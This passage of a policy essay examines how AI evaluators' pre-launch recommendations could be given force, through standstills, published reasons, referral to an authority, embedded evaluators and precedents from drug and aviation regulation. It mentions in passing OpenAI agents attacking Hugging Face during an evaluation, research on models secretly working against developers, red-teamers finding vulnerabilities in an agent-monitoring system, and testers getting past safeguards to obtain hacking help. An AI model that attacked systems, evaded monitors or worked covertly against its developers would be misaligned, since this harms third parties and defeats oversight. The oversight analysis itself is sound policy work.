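In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government normally replies to the committee's reports, but ministers don't have to follow its recommendations, much as AI companies don't have to follow UK AISI's.

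Ministers have few other tools for holding back a model. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to restrict access to an online service in serious cases. That law deals mainly with illegal content and the protection of children, and it covers only some chatbots, so it is poorly suited to acting on a finding about pathogens or hacking. Britain's export controls apply to technology leaving the country, so they would do little to stop British customers using a model that runs on American servers. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London.

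The British government could tell its own departments not to buy the model, and the National Cyber Security Centre could publicly warn organizations about it. Either step would embarrass the company but leave the model on the market. Many people consider Britain's institute the best AI evaluator in the world, but the country has almost no legal means of acting on its advice.

### China's check before launch

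China already has a working process for controlling the release of AI services. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization". Carvao (2026) explains in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that services open to the public go through this process with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

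In practice, a company needs officials to accept its filing before it can open a chatbot to the public. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after getting approval. Officials can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

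The assessment also has a pass mark, which the American and British institutes lack. A 2024 technical document for these assessments tells companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. It must also answer nearly all of a sample of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

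These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model and use it internally without completing the process, which weakens the claim that any check before launch must halt technical progress. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models under these rules, although nobody knows how much faster they would have progressed without the rules.

Opponents of a veto can also point to the Chinese system, which the regulator uses to control political speech. Many of the test questions check whether a chatbot says what the government allows. Carvao warns that an American safety review could "drift into a licensing regime" unless Congress limits it to clearly defined dangers, with deadlines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference.

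The Chinese test also provides little information about the dangers CAISI and UK AISI look for. A chatbot that gives 1,000 acceptable answers about history, health and politics can still be very good at breaking into a hospital's network.

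## What terms would give a recommendation real effect

China is unusual in checking AI services before they open to the public. Congress is unlikely to require a similar check before its new session begins in January, but CAISI and an American company could set up much of the same process by contract. The current agreements apparently commit companies to little beyond giving access. The table lists ten terms that could give CAISI's advice consequences and shows which need a statute.

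| Term | Failure it prevents | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger and standard of evidence | The two sides argue about how serious the finding is until launch day | Contract |
| Access to the final model and its safeguards | The company dismisses the finding as out of date | Contract, or a statute for companies that won't sign |
| Written recommendation from a named official | Nobody can prove later what the institute advised | The institute's own rules |
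| Standstill | The company launches before anyone has considered the advice | Contract, though a statute is easier to enforce |
| Duty to comply or give reasons | The company ignores the advice without explanation | Contract |
| Publication, with secrets removed | Customers and investors never hear of the advice | Contract, plus a statute to stop officials from suppressing it |
| Referral to an authority that can issue an order | The company sits out the standstill and then launches anyway | Statute |
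| Penalty | Breaking the terms costs less than keeping them | Contract for modest sums, statute for fines |
| Appeal and expiry date | Mistaken or outdated advice holds up a good model | Contract for advice, statute for orders |
| Cover for internal use | The model does damage before its release | Contract, or a statute for companies that won't sign |

### The finding and the person who signs it

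The trigger is the finding that puts the other terms into effect. "The model is unsafe" would be a poor trigger because people can argue about it indefinitely. A better one might be that testers, with the final safeguards switched on, got working help with an attack on a company network in at least 3 of 20 attempts, and that a second team repeated the result. The company can check whether this happened without agreeing on how much harm would follow. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research explains that we can rarely learn much from test results beyond the settings tested, which is a good reason to tie the trigger to a test result and not to a prediction.

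The agreement should also specify how strong the evidence must be. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one possible scale, the four "AI Assurance Levels" that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute defined in January. A contract could accept a lower level for a two-week delay than for a three-month one. Policy proposals tend to be vague on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint covers the preemption of state law in far more detail than its thresholds, its measurement methods or the organizations that would do the assessments.

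Testers need the final model with its final safeguards, and a minimum time with both. Otherwise the company could deliver the model two days before launch and truthfully say that nobody had advised against it. The agreement could forbid a launch until the institute has had the final version for ten days. If the company changed a safeguard after that, it would have to report the change and let the testers repeat any attack that had worked.

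The institute also needs some secrecy, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers who write of one privately run benchmark that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this protection to matter most in cybersecurity and government evaluations.

CAISI's director should sign the recommendation and state in it which release it covers, which finding supports it and what would change the director's mind. If a tester only phoned, the company could claim it had misunderstood. With a signed recommendation, Congress would also have someone to question, and a company that had heard from three agencies would have one official position. CAISI could probably adopt this rule without asking any company, although its superiors in the Commerce Department could overrule it.

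### Waiting, answering and publishing

The standstill should begin when the company receives the recommendation and last fourteen days, which is enough time for many repairs but short enough for a company to accept in advance. Each finding should support only one standstill, or the institute could block a model forever by repeating the same recommendation every two weeks. The terms could also let the company give the model to a few selected defenders during the standstill, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

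Before the standstill ends, the company would have to follow the recommendation or explain in writing why it won't. In a useful explanation, the company says whether it accepts the finding, what it has fixed and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Both documents should be public by launch day, without details that would help an attacker. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but only as far as necessary, and they would have to note what kind of material they removed. The same rule would suit an evaluator's advice. Readers need to know that testers got past the safeguards and how hard it was, but not the technique.

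This is workable because evaluators already write public reports that draw on secret material. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report. METR tries to tell readers wherever its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see.

A contract can get the company's consent to publication, but only Congress could reliably protect CAISI from its own superiors, who reportedly stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

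### Orders, penalties and appeals

A determined company could wait out the standstill, publish its reasons and release the model. To prevent that, someone needs the power to order a longer delay.

Anthropic's framework contains the most detailed design for such a power. A government agency could act if:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
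- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the violation, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The condition about time and access would help in the three-week case, because delivering the model two days before launch could itself be a violation.

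But read literally, the framework would let a company release one dangerous model and only then lose the right to release the next, because the condition about catastrophic harm covers models "as deployed" and the ban applies to "further" models. This may just be loose drafting, since Amodei wrote in the accompanying essay that he wants the government to block unsafe releases as well as reverse them, but a legislature should still fix it.

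Penalties have to exceed what the company gains by breaking the terms. A contract can set a penalty in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce one far above CAISI's loss, which would be small. A statute can set a fine that doesn't depend on that loss.

Waiting out a standstill should not protect a company from lawsuits either. In an essay of 30 November, which Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei took a similar position on AI legislation. He wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the law.

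Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, so the company needs a quick way to challenge a finding. A contract could have three outside experts review the advice within five days. If the government issues an order, the company should be able to challenge it in court. The advice should also lapse if the institute fails to retest a repaired model within, say, ten days.

### Use inside the company

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, so a standstill on public release would not have stopped them. The recommendation should therefore state whether it also covers the company's own use of the model.

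A complete ban on internal use would often do more harm than good, because engineers have to run a model to repair it. The June order against Anthropic risked this problem because it covered the company's foreign employees. A narrower term could let staff continue to test the model and use it for programming, but keep its agents off the open internet until the repair is ready.

### Lessons from drugs, plane crashes, foreign investment and bird flu

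A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days, and the trial can begin, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold.

In the 1980s, one commenter wanted most clinical holds to wait until the company had used up its appeals. FDA replied in *New drug, antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations* that the procedures have to suit reviewers who have little time to decide. Companies later got some protection from a rule described in FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999). The agency must reply within 30 days after a company has fully answered the concerns behind a hold and asked for its removal.

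The lesson for AI is to put a short wait before every launch, so that an objection can stop the launch before it causes harm. But a single short wait protects people much less from AI than from drugs. An early drug trial usually involves a small number of volunteers who have accepted the risk, and the company still needs the FDA's approval before it can sell the drug. An AI model can reach millions of people on its first day, and it may harm people who have never used it.

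The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, but it can only recommend changes. According to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer in writing within 90 days, with either a timetable for adopting the recommendation or reasons for refusing it. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations.

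The board also grades the answers. *Aviation Recommendations*, a web page of PHMSA, the agency that regulates hazardous materials, lists grades that include "Open Unacceptable Response". The NTSB applies similar pressure to Congress. It published a table showing that an aviation bill, the ALERT Act, did not require equipment that receives other aircraft's positions in any of five types of airspace where the board had recommended it.

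Like the board, an AI institute could publish every refusal and say whether the reasons are good enough. But the comparison fails because the legal duty to answer falls on a cabinet secretary, not on a private company with a product to sell. The board also usually investigates accidents after they happen, while an AI institute warns about ones that may never happen. And 90 days to answer is far too long when a company plans to launch in six days.

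An agreement with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments, might require an investor to store data in the United States or accept an outside monitor. In 2024 the committee disclosed that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty for violating such an agreement.

Investors accept these terms because the president can block or undo their deal. Companies will sign enforceable promises when they need the government's permission for something valuable. An AI company doesn't need permission to launch, so CAISI has little to offer in return for a promise to wait. Anthropic did need the government's permission in June, but even then the promises it published included no duty to wait. Mitigation agreements also tend to last for years, while an AI company may replace its best model within weeks.

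The closest precedent for a recommendation against release comes from biology. Two research teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication, and the researchers also paused their experiments.

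Officials never set up a practical way to share the missing details with scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and newer information. It voted unanimously to support full publication of one paper and 12 to 6 to support full publication of the other. Both appeared within about three months.

Advice without legal force can therefore delay a publication for months, but the advisers should state from the start what would change their minds. The journals had much less to lose than an AI company. The board could also read each paper in full, while testers can only sample what a model might do. Caution before publication mattered more for the flu studies than it does for most AI launches, because a company can withdraw a hosted model but nobody can recall a published paper.

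### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They would also report incidents and help assess how companies train their models.

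By mid-October six METR employees were working inside Anthropic with company hardware and office space. They have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

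OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Zvi describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will study misbehavior in one large training run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

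Zvi welcomes the work but says it doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge, because the projects are short and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also considered the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked his colleagues why they were still discussing it after Altman's promise.

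Inside access can still reveal things that a pre-release test would miss. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

Embedded evaluators tell the company what they find and can publish some of it. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

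OpenAI's terms let Apollo publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is awkward because the public has no other way to learn about those models.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

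No embedded evaluator is known to have the power to delay a launch, and their reports may come too late to influence one. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions. If OpenAI lets a launch date override its tests, that assessment might reveal it, but probably only after the launch.

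In the three-week case, embedded evaluators would be most useful for checking the company's reasons. If the company claimed that its engineers had found a flaw in CAISI's test, an evaluator working in the same building could find out whether they had. The announced terms don't mention a right to take such information straight to CAISI. Adding one would take little effort and would not require publishing any trade secrets.

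Another weakness is that evaluators lack independence, since the companies choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work as an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own framework describes a better arrangement, in which agencies rate evaluators and companies are randomly assigned highly rated ones, particularly in high-stakes cases.

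### One launch under three sets of terms

Suppose the institute has had the final model since day 14, and the company plans to launch on day 30. On day 24 the institute's director advises against the launch because testers got past the safeguards and obtained real help with breaking into computer networks.

The company's engineers finish a repair on day 34. A three-day retest shows that the attack still works, but less often. The engineers finish a second repair on day 49, and it passes a retest on day 52. The managers want to launch as early as the terms allow, and only the terms differ between the columns.

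| Day | Access only | 14-day standstill with published reasons | Standstill with referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | The company receives the advice | The company receives the advice and may not launch before day 38 | The same, and the authority also receives the advice |
| 25–29 | Engineers start the repair, and managers keep the launch date | Engineers start the repair, and managers move the launch date | The same, and the authority asks both sides for evidence |
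| 30 | The company launches the faulty model | No launch | No launch; the authority hears both sides |
| 34 | Engineers finish the first repair, which goes live the next day | The company sends the institute its reply and the repaired model | The same, with a copy of the reply to the authority |
| 37 | The retest fails, and the company hears privately | The retest fails | The retest fails, and the authority orders a delay of up to 30 days |
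| 38 | The model stays on sale | Both sides publish, and the company launches with the partial repair | Both sides publish, and the company appeals |
| 48 | No change | No change | A judge upholds the order |
| 50 | The second repair goes live | The second repair goes live | The institute retests the second repair |
| 52 | The retest succeeds | The retest succeeds | The retest succeeds, and the order ends |
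| 53 | No change | No change | The company launches |

Under an access-only agreement, the public can use a faulty model for 20 days. For the first five days, the original attack works as well as it did in the test. The company keeps every promise it made, and its customers may never hear about the advice.

The 14-day standstill moves the launch back by eight days. Customers never get the model with its original fault, but they get the partly repaired one for 12 days, which is plenty of time for a capable attacker. The company also has to publish its reasons for launching after a failed retest. Its lawyers might persuade the managers to wait for the second repair to avoid publishing those reasons.

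With referral, the launch comes 23 days late and the public never gets a model with the known fault. If each month of delay costs $200 million, the invented figure used earlier, the eight-day delay costs about $53 million and the 23-day delay about $153 million.

The terms should also work when the institute is wrong. Suppose the testers accidentally used an old classifier, and the real safeguards would have stopped the attack. If the company proves this on day 31 and the institute withdraws its advice, the company can launch on day 32 under either standstill. If the institute refuses to admit the mistake, the standstill ends on day 38. In the worst case, the authority repeats the mistake and a judge corrects it on day 48, so the company launches on day 49, 19 days late. Access-only terms cause no delay, which is their main advantage.

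### Objections to access only

Critics of this version can point to the 20 days in the worked case. Its defenders can reply that companies usually repair what testers report, and that a company is more open with an institute that can't hurt it. Both replies have some force. The company did repair the fault just as quickly under access only, but its customers had the faulty model during the repair. Openness is also less useful if the institute can't act before the launch on what it learns.

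### Objections to the standstill

A common worry is that publication could attract attackers. On day 38 of the worked case, the institute would announce that someone can get past the safeguards of a model on sale. Redacting the technique helps, but a skilled attacker may only need to know that one exists. The institute could publish a short notice on launch day with its recommendation and a rough rating of the danger, then publish its full reasons after the safeguards are repaired.

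Companies may also fear that evaluators will leak their secrets. The risk is real, but companies already accept it when they provide access, and a standstill adds little to it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps some information from most of METR's own staff. A government institute can also use its classified systems.

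A contract could put careful companies at a disadvantage, because their rivals can refuse to sign. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any AI policy to avoid this. One solution is to start the standstill only after all the main competitors have signed, much like the promises in Han and colleagues' model of an AI race. Each company could sign separately with CAISI, which would probably raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement among competitors. But any one of them could then block the scheme by refusing to sign, and a statute would be the only remedy.

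### Objections to referral

Opponents of a veto will object that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. Anthropic's framework contains several protections against this. The agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of the risk, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. It might also have to sue the company to get an order. In an emergency it could issue an order before going to court, but the order would lapse if a court did not uphold it in time.

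These protections would have helped Anthropic in June. They would also move some of the political pressure from the agency to the evaluator, because officials who wanted to stop a model would need an unfavorable finding. The institute's director would therefore need protection from dismissal during an evaluation, though CAISI's turnover of directors in 2026 would make that protection hard to trust.

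Other critics fear the opposite, that the industry would control its regulator. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them. Assigning evaluators at random and publishing their findings would make such control harder, though large companies would still have the most influence over the tests and standards.

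A law can also protect companies so much that the government can rarely use it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a model. A high bar makes sense for a permanent ban, but Congress could reasonably accept weaker evidence for an order that lasts at most 30 days and ends when a repair works.

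The institute would also need enough people to meet the deadlines. CAISI is small, and several companies may launch models in the same month. In June a bipartisan draft bill proposed $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. With much less money, CAISI might miss the retest on day 52, and the company would either lose sales for no good reason or launch a model that nobody had checked.
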